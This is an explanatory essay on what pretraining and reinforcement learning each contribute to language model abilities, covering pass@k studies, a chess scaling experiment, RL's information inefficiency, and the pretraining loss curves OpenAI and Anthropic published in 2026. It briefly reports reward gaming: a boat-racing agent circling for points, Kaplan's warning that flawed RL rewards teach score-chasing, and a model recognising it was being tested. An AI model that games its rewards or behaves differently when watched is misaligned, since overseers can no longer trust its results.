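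A model that guesses often enough will get some numerical answers right by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind rare successes. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they looked at problems that a model got right in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one solution had sound reasoning. Programming tests gave the same crossing curves, and luck plays almost no part in them because the code must pass every check. In the coding and visual tests, however, the starting models had already received some post-training, so they were not strictly base models.

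The base models also solved nearly all the problems that the RL models solved. Yue and colleagues measured how probable the RL model's answers were under the base model, and found them similar to the answers the base model was most likely to produce. They checked this on only two problems, so the pass@k curves are stronger evidence for their conclusion that all the reasoning was already present in the base model.

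Six RL methods produced similar narrowing, and each left the trained model's pass@1 more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Raising the RL model's temperature to make its answers as varied as the base model's helped slightly but did not close the gap.

### Longer training and better sampling

Yue and colleagues tested RL runs that were small by later standards. One of their coding models trained for 832 steps on 12,000 problems, whereas Beam's developers generated more than 100 million attempts over four weeks. Increasing the number of answers per problem from 8 to 32 raised pass@k a little, but the base model still overtook the RL model. They left open whether much more RL would change the result.

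It might, because RL on easier problems can raise the success rate on harder ones until the model can learn from those too. In the table for groups of eight, raising the chance of success from 0.1% to 10% makes about 70 times as many groups useful. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base* (2026) argues that RL on problems ordered in this way, called a curriculum, can take a model past the limits of its base.

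Long tasks also make it harder to say that an ability was "already there" before RL. If a base model gets each step of a 20-step task right half the time, it will complete the task about once in a million attempts. If RL raises its accuracy to 99% per step, it will succeed 82% of the time. No one would have found the solution by sampling the base model, even though RL could be described as only making an existing solution more likely. Yue and colleagues acknowledge the extreme version of this point, that random tokens would also produce a correct answer eventually. They consider their result meaningful because the base models succeeded within 128 to 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number to run.

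Another reply is that the ability is already in the base model, and better sampling might replace RL. One candidate method is to raise the probability of each complete answer to a power α above 1, then rescale so the probabilities sum to 1. This differs from lowering the temperature, which acts on one token at a time. For example, one opening line might have a probability of 0.6 and lead to six equally likely solutions, while another has a probability of 0.4 and leads to only one. A temperature near 0 selects the first opening, but a high power α favours the second, because its one solution has a probability of 0.4 and the other six have 0.1 each.

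If RL did no more than this, a good sampler could get the same results without changing any weights. The proposal is testable because raising probabilities to a power never changes their order. Suppose a chess model gives a correct move a probability of 50% and two wrong moves 30% and 20%. With α at 3, the correct move rises to 78%. But if the correct move starts at 4%, behind wrong moves at 60% and 36%, it falls to 0.02%. Uniform sharpening makes a model more confident in the answer it already ranks highest, even when that answer is wrong.

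### A chess experiment with both stages under control

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this test as part of a larger experiment. They chose chess because a program can check every move, and because even small models play well enough to study, so a team can train many of them. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on human games written as text, then fine-tuned them on puzzles with written reasoning. The reasoning was a branching tree of possible continuations of the game, generated by a pretrained model, and contained no English. In the RL stage, a model earned a reward of 1 for a puzzle if every move was correct and 0 otherwise.

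The researchers compared 36 combinations of pretraining and RL and fitted a joint scaling law:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

R is the share of puzzles solved on the first attempt, L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of weights, T is the number of pretraining tokens and C is the RL compute. C₀ is a reference value of C, fixed at 10²⁰ FLOP. The function f gives the score after C₀ of RL compute, and g gives the points that each tenfold increase in RL compute adds.

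Lower pretraining loss raises f. More pretraining tokens raise g, and extra weights raise it slightly. Suppose one model scores 50% with the reference amount of RL and gains 8 points per tenfold increase in RL compute, while a better-pretrained model scores 60% and gains 10 points. The second model would match the first model's 50% with a tenth of the reference RL compute.

Pretraining loss predicted scores after RL very well, with a rank correlation of −0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP of RL and −0.99 at 10²⁰. It predicted scores before RL less closely, which fits the view that RL brings out differences already present in the pretrained models. Because no score can exceed 100%, the law applies only while scores are still rising steadily, so it relied on puzzles of medium difficulty.

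The team also looked for the best split of a fixed compute budget between pretraining and RL. For the model with 20 million weights, RL's share in the best-performing runs rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. The fitted law gave a best share of about 20% for a model with 50 million weights and 28% for one with 680 million. Extra RL compute did not make up for weak pretraining. The chess shares are well below what Lambert's figures suggest for Beam or Inkling 2 Small, but the largest budget in the chess calculation was about a twenty-thousandth of the compute estimated for GPT-4, and Shen's team counted FLOP, not GPU-hours. The evidence that RL's best share rises with total compute comes only from the chess experiment, since Lambert's figures show only that RL's share has grown over time.

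With more attempts per problem, the results matched Yue's. Pass@16, the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, stayed nearly flat during RL in all but the smallest of the four models tested, and sometimes fell. More pretraining was often a better way to raise it than RL.

Because the researchers could compute the probability of every legal move, they could also see why. They compared each model before and after RL and sorted the changes on individual puzzles into categories, of which three stood out:

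- The correct move was already among the model's top three, and RL made it more likely.
- The correct move had a probability below 5%, and RL brought it into the top three.
- The correct move stayed outside the top three, and RL made the model's preferred wrong move more likely.

The first kind of change dominated on easy puzzles, and the other two became more common as the puzzles got harder. A single power α described the overall effect only moderately well, and the best value varied widely between positions. RL in this experiment therefore did more than sharpen the model's existing preferences, and some of its effects were harmful.

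Shen and colleagues describe the second category as discovery, but a 5% threshold is loose. A model that gives the right move a 4% chance has about a 50% chance of finding it at least once in 16 attempts. The experiment also measured change from a fine-tuned model that had already learned to write out its reasoning. The results are more convincing as evidence against uniform sharpening than as evidence that RL produces solutions that were absent before.

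After RL, the models considered more alternatives at each point and proposed better moves, but they did not search deeper and still had trouble with continuations longer than five moves. This is a warning sign for work that takes many dependent steps, though larger models with richer reasoning may behave differently.

A smaller test on mathematics suggests that the joint law extends beyond chess. The team took 14 checkpoints of one language model with a billion weights, saved after 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of pretraining, and gave each the same fine-tuning and RL. Checkpoints with more pretraining again scored higher after RL and improved faster during it.

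### The cost of one bit per attempt

Even if RL can find new solutions, it may be an inefficient way to do so. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord of Oxford University estimates that an hour of RL gives a model between a thousand and a million times less information than an hour of pretraining.

The result of an attempt is either right or wrong, so it carries at most one bit of information, even if the attempt is 10,000 tokens long. By comparison, Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.94 is equivalent to 2.8 bits per token, or 28,000 bits over a text of the same length. Much of that loss is a floor set by unpredictability in the text, which a model can't learn from. The published constants put the remainder at about 3,600 bits.

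Dwarkesh Podcast's *bits per sample* splits the problem in two:

bits per FLOP = samples per FLOP × bits per sample

RL gets few samples per FLOP because each sample is a whole attempt. It also gets few bits per sample when success is rare, because a failure that everyone expected is hardly news. With a success rate of p, the average information in one result is

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

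This is 1 bit at a success rate of 50%, 0.08 bits at 1% and 0.01 bits at 0.1%.

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models to compare RL training with letting a model use more compute to answer. Matching the gain from 100 times more compute at the answering stage takes about 10,000 times more RL training compute. A forum version of the essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, extends the estimate to the jumps between GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4, each of which took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Other researchers had estimated that 1,000 times more compute at the answering stage improves a model about as much as one such jump. If RL requires the square of that increase, the same improvement would take a million times more RL training compute.

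Ord attributes the rapid gains of 2025 to RL starting from a very low base. Lambert's figures show that this advantage shrinks quickly as RL's share of computing time grows. When RL took 5% as much computing time as pretraining, increasing RL tenfold raised the combined total by less than half. At Beam's ratio, it would multiply the total by almost seven.

However, low information per attempt does not by itself explain poor returns to scale. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining for the same gain, each tenfold increase in compute would still help just as much. Returns get worse only if feedback per FLOP keeps shrinking, which could happen as developers move to longer tasks. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* also objects that there is little data on how RL scales and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly.

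### Why RL worked better than expected

Millidge initially agreed with Ord, then looked for another explanation because RL kept succeeding. Millidge's *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) centers on the observation that RL often takes a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred or a few thousand steps. Gains sometimes appear within ten steps, whereas pretraining achieves almost nothing in so few steps.

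Millidge answers that most of the vast number of bits from pretraining concern wording and other details that don't affect whether a task succeeds, while RL's few bits all concern success. In the coat example, the effects of incidental phrases cancel when an update uses both right and wrong answers. Fine-tuning on answers 1 and 4 alone would instead teach the model to copy every phrase in them. Millidge reports that repeated fine-tuning of this kind works less well than RL, even though it provides a signal at every token.

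The essay gives no measurements to support this hypothesis. It also overstates how clean the signal is, since in any one group the incidental tokens move as much as the important ones, and Millidge concedes in a note that RL's signal may vary a lot from sample to sample. In the parity study, training only on the model's own correct answers was enough, but that task had just two kinds of answer, so there was little incidental detail to interfere.

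Millidge accepts part of Ord's argument. A few well-targeted bits of information can adjust a model that is already close to doing a task, but they cannot teach it a language from scratch. Mid-training therefore matters, because its plentiful signal can bring the model close enough to learn the rest through RL.

Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, spoke in September 2026 with Millidge, chief technology officer of the model developer Zyphra, and two other researchers. 张, in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* (How far are we from RSI?), a Chinese account of the conversation, reports Millidge's estimate that mid-training on synthetic reasoning already takes a model 80% of the way to its final state after RL. If so, much of what people credit to RL comes from next-token training on carefully chosen text.

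O'Neill said that a model's success rate on a single task can jump from 0.5% to 90% during RL. Averaging over dozens of tasks turns these jumps into a smooth curve. GRPO would produce such a jump. With groups of eight attempts, only about 4% of groups provide any learning signal at a success rate of 0.5%, but the share grows as the model improves, so early progress makes later progress faster. O'Neill also said that RL changes the weights very little, which protects the model's existing knowledge and limits how much RL can add.

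Schulman stressed that models generalise in ways nobody had good reason to expect, including from tasks with checkable answers to tasks that are harder to check. He also recalled an early intuition at OpenAI that next-token prediction would never lead to intelligence, because the important part of the loss was so small that noise would obscure it. Next-token prediction worked anyway, which is a reason for caution about Millidge's explanation, since it relies on a similar argument about signal and noise.

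RL can narrow the range of a model's outputs, which a success rate does not measure. According to Schulman, models trained with RL reuse the same themes and character names in their stories. Yue and colleagues also found a narrower range of answers in mathematics, which left some problems unsolved after hundreds of attempts.

### Consequences for the pretraining-only and two-stage claims

Yue's results give some support to the claim that a model's abilities come from pretraining, but much less to the claim that pretraining alone is enough for automation. A base model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts is useful when a program can pick out the correct answer. If it drafts 100 tax returns and one is right, an accountant still has to find it, and a majority vote would probably choose an incorrect return. Employers need the first attempt to be good, which is what RL improves most reliably.

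A defender of the pretraining-only claim could reply that a larger base model would also succeed more often on its first attempt. The chess experiment supports this, since more pretraining raised first-attempt scores at every model size. In the same experiment, however, a developer with a fixed budget did better by spending part of it on RL, and the best share for RL grew with the budget. The comparison at equal cost matters more because broad task automation has to be affordable.

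Yue and colleagues tested a small model that had learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek R1. It solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, which an RL-trained model from the same base had not done. The small model learned by predicting tokens, but R1's skill came partly from RL. Lambert doubts that any base model with almost no training on written reasoning still exists, which would make it hard to test the pretraining-only claim fairly on a current model.

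The evidence fits the two-stage claim better, because pretraining makes successes common enough for RL to work on, and RL then makes them dependable. Whether this is enough for most jobs depends on how far the improvement spreads beyond the rewarded tasks. Millidge's essay describes RL as producing large gains on those tasks and little or no change elsewhere. Schulman's remarks are more optimistic, and Millidge also said in the September discussion that RL already generalises to some extent.

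The three researchers also estimated when AI would be able to do general remote office work, including carrying out a complex month-long project and collaborating with others. O'Neill expected this in about a year where tasks have good software interfaces, and in two years where the AI must use a browser. Schulman thought a usable version would take about a year but would be better at some things than others. Millidge said three years, because real jobs contain many small, unusual tasks. He also expected some fields to lag because nobody would assign the compute, even though AI could learn them. Lambert estimates that a current large run uses about a million RL environments. Many jobs have no answer that a program could check.

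## What the loss curves published in 2026 show

Researchers who train small models can vary pretraining and RL separately, but outsiders had no pretraining losses for the largest commercial models until late 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic published them for models going back to GPT-3.5 and Claude 1. Some of these models have almost the same pretraining loss but were trained very differently afterwards, so comparing them gives a rough natural experiment on what each stage contributed.

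### OpenAI's measurements

Pachocki published OpenAI's losses on 22 November 2026. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), the losses cover 13 models, and OpenAI measured all of them on the same held-out code from its own codebase. Developers exclude held-out data from training so that a model cannot lower its loss by memorising it.

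overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) (Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curves) gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI had not released by November. The geometric mean probability assigned to the correct next token was therefore about 37% for GPT-3.5 and about 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.94 can't be fairly compared with these losses, because it refers to different text and code is usually easier to predict.

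If Pachocki is right that other methods mostly make use of what a model learns in pretraining, then RL can achieve more with a better base model, and pretraining loss is the best single guide to what AI will be able to do.

He therefore proposes that companies agree on loss values at which each would stop until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to continue. According to 机器之心, he chose loss because it summarises a wide range of abilities in one number, it doesn't reach a maximum as benchmark scores do, and developers can measure it before RL begins.

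According to overfeed.news, Pachocki also says that written reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity. If a model can solve a problem only by thinking about it for an hour, its pretraining loss does not measure that ability.

### Better models at the same loss

The loss of OpenAI's models barely changed from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Mowshowitz concludes that the company's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. The exception was GPT-4.5, which was larger.

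The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) shows how much the models improved. It combines results from many benchmarks into one score, on a scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI scores GPT-4 at 125.8 and GPT-5.2 at 152.0. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, with slightly different results.

| Model | Release | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's version of the index | Epoch AI's index |
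|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on Anthropic's version and about 18 higher on Epoch AI's. That is roughly the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The improvement came after pretraining, so pretraining loss alone is a poor guide to what a finished model can do.

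GPT-4.5 shows what better pretraining can do by itself. OpenAI did not train it to reason at length, yet it scores about 10 points above GPT-4o. This gain is substantial, but less than half of o3's gain on Anthropic's version. The figures don't show which gain cost more.

o3's lead over GPT-4o is not due to RL alone. Epoch AI tested o3 at its high reasoning setting, which lets the model write a long chain of reasoning before it answers, whereas GPT-4o answers almost immediately. The difference therefore reflects both extra training and extra computing time when answering. These effects are hard to separate even in principle, because RL is much of the reason o3 can use the extra time well.

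Some of the gain may also have come from mid-training on worked reasoning, which Millidge thinks produces most of the improvement usually credited to RL. If OpenAI did this mid-training after measuring the loss, o3's improvement would be partly due to next-token prediction on different text.

The highest ECI score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, began growing 40% faster in October 2024. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI notes that heavier RL, longer reasoning and more computing power per answer all arrived within a few months of each other.

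Progress did not speed up on one of the four measures in that analysis, WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL has not concentrated on such conditions. If so, this is a small piece of evidence that gains from RL are limited to tasks similar to those developers train on, which is the main worry about the two-stage claim.

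The timing also varied by company. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models caused the 2024 speed-up, while Anthropic's rate of improvement did not double until late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that both changes came from large-scale RL for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. However, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that reasons at length, in February 2025, so this explanation works only if Anthropic's early RL was fairly small in scale.

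### The fall in 2026

Cotra, who works at METR, and Denain and Cunningham fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's losses by release date, leaving out its unreleased model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Other reasonable fits make the later decline between four and ten times as fast, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (METR suggests an explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and the capability measures, 2026).

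The slower rate is an average of two different periods. Almost all of the decline before 2026 happened between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, when the loss fell by about 0.08 in roughly a year. From GPT-4 to o3, it fell by less than 0.01 in two years. The loss therefore fell about twice as fast in 2026 as it did between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and far more than seven times as fast as it did between GPT-4 and o3.

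Pachocki says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If the loss kept falling from the unreleased model's 0.732 at the rate of METR's steeper trend line, it would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. This projection is based on a few months of releases.

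Pachocki matched the mathematical results to the loss after the results were known. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, said nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the chart. Setting a limit at 0.70 would therefore mean guessing what lies beyond it. The results also don't show what pretraining achieved alone, because mathematics is also the subject in which RL has some of its best-checked rewards.

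*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, offers one of several explanations for the sudden fall. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years before it finished a model known as Spud around March 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The post argues that OpenAI may have fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements it had accumulated and used computing power that was already available for a larger run.

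The published losses fit this account reasonably well. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year, more slowly than from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. If a backlog of advances caused the steep decline, the decline would soon slow, because a backlog can clear only once. Pachocki instead thinks a similar burst of pretraining advances could come as early as 2027. Losses from OpenAI's 2027 models should help show which view is right.

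Another possible problem is the tokenizer, which OpenAI changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer cut the same code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would equal 0.859 on the old one, and GPT-4o would be clearly better than GPT-4 at prediction. The flat period would be less flat than it looks. But this change cannot explain the fall in 2026, and it doesn't affect the comparison between GPT-4o and o3, which both came after it.

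Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape may be an artefact of the measurement. According to Ivanov's summary in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ord argues that developers now emphasise code more in training, so a model could become much better at predicting OpenAI's code without improving as much at anything else. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve, but notes that OpenAI itself admits the held-out dataset is small.

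Ivanov measured the losses of publicly available base models on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended. The three measures agreed so closely that using one in place of another made little difference to his results. This weakens Ord's objection but does not refute it, because OpenAI may have changed its data more sharply than those developers did. Even an accurate measurement on one company's code gives little information about accounting or nursing.

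### Why other indices show no break

Neither the ECI nor METR's own index, the MCI, changed pace when OpenAI's loss began to fall steeply. If lower loss means greater ability, the ECI should have risen faster in 2026. Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed an explanation in a note of 5 December, which Techkoll describes.

They think that models differ both in how well they predict each token and in how well they use additional output tokens. Improving either ability can raise benchmark scores, and the balance between the two has changed over time in OpenAI's models. The ECI and the MCI let models write long answers, so their scores reflect both abilities.

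Suppose that better use of long reasoning added 12 points to an index in 2025 and better prediction added 2, and that in 2026 they added 4 and 10. The index would rise by 14 points in both years, which would hide the fact that the loss had started to fall much faster.

The explanation is a hypothesis, and METR reviews notes like this one less thoroughly than its reports. If it is right, tests that prevent a model from writing out its reasoning should show faster progress in 2026. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gives some support for the underlying link. It gathers evidence that models with lower pretraining loss can do more without written reasoning.

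The index's scale could also explain the steady line. Its points come from a statistical model of benchmark results, and a rise from 150 to 160 may not be the same improvement as a rise from 170 to 180. The steady line is therefore weak evidence that ability grew steadily.

### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's model losses and argued against relying on them as a limit. The following values come from 机器之心.

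| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's version of the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
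| Claude Fable 5.2 | September 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic measured these losses on its own data and in its own units, so its lower numbers do not mean that Claude predicts text better than OpenAI's models. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable.

Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026. It had fallen by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Mythos Preview had a loss of 0.250 in April 2026, and from that model to the unreleased one in November, the loss fell at a rate of about 0.043 a year. METR finds the change less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was nearly flat. This difference fits gw's account of a backlog at OpenAI, but the speed-up at both companies suggests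 that OpenAI's delayed projects are not the whole explanation.

The Claude models show the same pattern as GPT-4o and o3. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the index rose by more than 10 points at the same loss. Among the later models, a given drop in loss also doesn't correspond to a consistent rise in the index. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the loss fell by 0.002 and the index rose by 4.7 points. From Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2, the loss fell by three times as much, but the index rose by only 2 points.

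### Kaplan's three objections

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit, and each affects how much a loss curve can tell us about a model's ability.

His first objection is that RL can greatly increase what a model can do while barely changing its loss. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Faisal reports that Kaplan thinks a model's loss indicates roughly the least it can do and doesn't limit its abilities. For example, GPT-4o's loss was a fair guide to how well it did at first, but not to what OpenAI could later build at the same loss.

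The second objection is that developers could easily make their losses look worse. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, add other objectives, or test a model on text in an unfamiliar format. Customers don't pay for low loss, so this would cost a company almost nothing. A company could look worse on a broad index of abilities only by selling a weaker product or lying about the results. No company had an incentive to look worse when it trained the models in the published curves, so the objection applies mainly to future figures.

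Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to apply much more RL to smaller base models. They might move next-token training into the RL stage, where it would not count towards the limit. He considers relying more on RL the more dangerous route, because a badly designed reward in any of the thousands of RL environments Anthropic runs can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated audits, misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, its smallest recent model, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most likely to recognise that it was being tested.

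The argument depends on the assumption that RL can substitute for some pretraining. In the chess experiment by Shen and colleagues, extra RL did not make up for weak pretraining, which is a reason to doubt that RL can substitute for it indefinitely. A company that froze its base models might therefore gain a lot from RL at first and less later.

### What the curves leave out about compute

Neither curve shows whether losses fell in 2026 because of more computing power or better methods, so the fall does not test any scaling law. A test would need loss plotted against training compute instead of date, which is how Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn.

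Nobody can calculate the missing figures from the scaling formula, because the lowest achievable loss on OpenAI's code is unknown. In the Chinchilla example, a hundredfold increase in compute halves the gap between a model's loss and this minimum. If the same holds here, going from GPT-4o's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's would take about 18 times as much effective compute if the minimum were 0.50, but about 245 times as much if it were 0.65.

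Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, 机器之心 reports. That is at most about five times Liu's estimate for GPT-4. Kaplan attributes most of the recent gains to better algorithms and thinks a company might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run. It would still need a great deal of compute for experiments, synthetic data and RL.

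Pretraining is clearly still improving, but much of the improvement came from using each FLOP more effectively. This supports the pretraining-only claim if it means that the same objective will lead to broad automation, but not if it means that larger runs alone will.

### Dividing the gains

Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress occurs without any change in loss. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. They ranged from 8 billion to a trillion weights. He fitted a straight-line relationship:

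ECI = a + b · (pretraining loss) + c · (release date)

The loss is corrected for differences between tokenizers. The coefficient c measures how much the score rises each year among models with equally good pretraining. The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores, with c estimated at 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the period, so about 52% of that pace would remain if pretraining loss stopped falling.

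This is the most direct estimate of the split, but it does not isolate RL's contribution, because the release date stands in for everything that improved over time, including supervised fine-tuning, mid-training and better use of long reasoning. Developers with strong base models may also be better at post-training, in which case the formula would attribute some of the gains from post-training to lower loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies, especially if a limit on loss led them to put all their effort into other methods.

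An even split would fit the two-stage claim better than the pretraining-only claim. It would also be hard to reconcile with a strong form of the experience claim, in which predicting human text contributes little, because about half the improvement would have accompanied better prediction. Pachocki could still answer that the other half came from harnessing abilities the model already had from pretraining. To test that, researchers would need to score a 2026 base model with only light tuning on the same tasks as the finished product, with the same thinking time.

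## The argument that systems must learn from their own actions

If RL mostly harnesses what pretraining has taught, as Pachocki thinks, human text remains the main source of a system's ability. The experience claim reverses this: systems must learn mainly from the results of their own actions, and human text should play a small part or none. Its best-known defenders are Richard Sutton, who helped to found RL and won the 2024 Turing Award, and his former student David Silver. Their argument has three premises:

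- A system that only predicts text has no goal in the world.
- Without a goal, it has no standard of success to learn from.
- Imitating people cannot take a system beyond what people already know.

These premises describe a base model fairly well. They are harder to apply to current systems, which are trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, run programs and receive the results.

### One reward, many abilities

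Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, proposed that all the abilities people associate with intelligence can arise from maximising a single reward. In their framework, an agent chooses each action Aₜ using the history Hₜ of everything it has observed and done, and the environment responds with a new observation:

Aₜ = α(Hₜ)

Oₜ₊₁ = ε(Hₜ, Aₜ, ηₜ)

Here α is the agent, ε is the environment and ηₜ is chance. The agent receives a reward at each step and tries to maximize the total. Its actions affect what it observes next, whereas in pretraining a wrong guess has no effect on the next token because the text is already written.

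Silver and his co-authors argue that in a rich enough environment, almost any reward demands a wide range of abilities. A squirrel that minimises hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals about where they are. They also imagine an agent that earns one point for every round pebble it collects. It would first need to recognise and pick up pebbles, but to collect more it might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, or build a company.

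Herbert Roitblat objected in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that the thesis is so vague as to be nearly meaningless, and that Silver and colleagues repeat it instead of giving specific evidence. Part of the thesis is true almost by definition, since an agent that collected as many pebbles as possible would have every ability that helps with collecting pebbles. The argument for prediction has the same weakness, because a perfect predictor would have every skill that affects text. Neither argument shows that a real training run would produce such an agent or predictor. Silver and colleagues conjecture that powerful RL agents will develop such abilities in practice, but they give no guarantee about how much experience this would take.

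Even if reward is enough to produce intelligence, other methods might also work, so the claim that systems must learn from their own actions needs further support. "Reward Is Enough" argues that the alternatives fall short. Prediction helps a system understand what it observes but gives it no rule for choosing actions. A fixed set of recordings can teach only what it already largely contains, so a huge collection of videos of squirrels gathering nuts would not show anyone how to build a nut harvester.

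### Whether a language model has a goal

Sutton applied these ideas to language models in September 2025, in an interview that Patel published as *Richard Sutton*. He defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and said that predicting the next token is not a goal because it changes nothing outside the system. He argued that pretraining therefore has no right answer except what some person happened to write. Without a right answer, a model cannot have prior knowledge either, because he considers prior knowledge a first guess at a truth that later experience can check.

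Patel replied that a model that wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad seems to have the goal of solving the problems, and asked why developers could not extend this to other fields. Sutton accepted that such a system has a goal but treated mathematics as a special case, because proving a theorem means working out the consequences of assumptions, whereas a system can learn how the physical world behaves only by acting in it.

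The exception extends beyond mathematics. When a model writes code, a test suite can check whether the code works, and the K2 Team used verifiers to check searches and tool use. Silver and his co-authors also count human ratings as a possible reward. By their definition, a language model trained with RL is an agent with a goal. The premises about goals are therefore true of base models but not of current systems, at least on the tasks developers train them on.

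A narrower objection comes from *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), which distinguishes rewards based on human judgement from "grounded" rewards that measure what an action caused. An expert who rates a model's health advice is guessing whether it will work, so the model can't discover advice that is better than the expert realises. Rewards based on resting heart rate, exam results or the strength of a new material would avoid this limit. A person's report that a cake tasted good also counts as grounded, because they have eaten it. The objection is fair for training on human preferences, but it doesn't apply to training models by running their code against tests.

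Agents can also earn grounded rewards without doing what people want. Transformer describes an early OpenAI experiment in which RL agents in a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Silver and Sutton suggest using feedback from users to gradually correct the reward, but acknowledge that this would not guarantee a perfect match with what people want.

Sutton also complained that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Patel pointed out that anyone can ask a model how a user is likely to respond. Sutton answered that this is not a real prediction, because the model does not change when its answer turns out to be wrong.

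### Training a model to predict what its commands will do

An experiment at Microsoft Research tested a remedy for this. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, trained language models to carry out tasks in a terminal, where the model types a command and the computer replies with text such as a list of files or an error message. Ordinary RL lets the model read these replies but adjusts only the probabilities of its own commands. ECHO adds a second term to the loss:

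L = L_GRPO(commands) + λ · L_env(terminal output)

The added term is the pretraining loss applied to the results of the model's own actions, with a weight λ of 0.05. The method needs no extra attempts because the model already computes the probabilities of those results when it processes the record of each attempt.

Suppose a model runs a program and the terminal prints that a file is missing. If every attempt in the group fails, the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. ECHO still makes the model better at predicting the error message. This matters because the smaller of the two base model sizes often succeeded in fewer than 15% of attempts.

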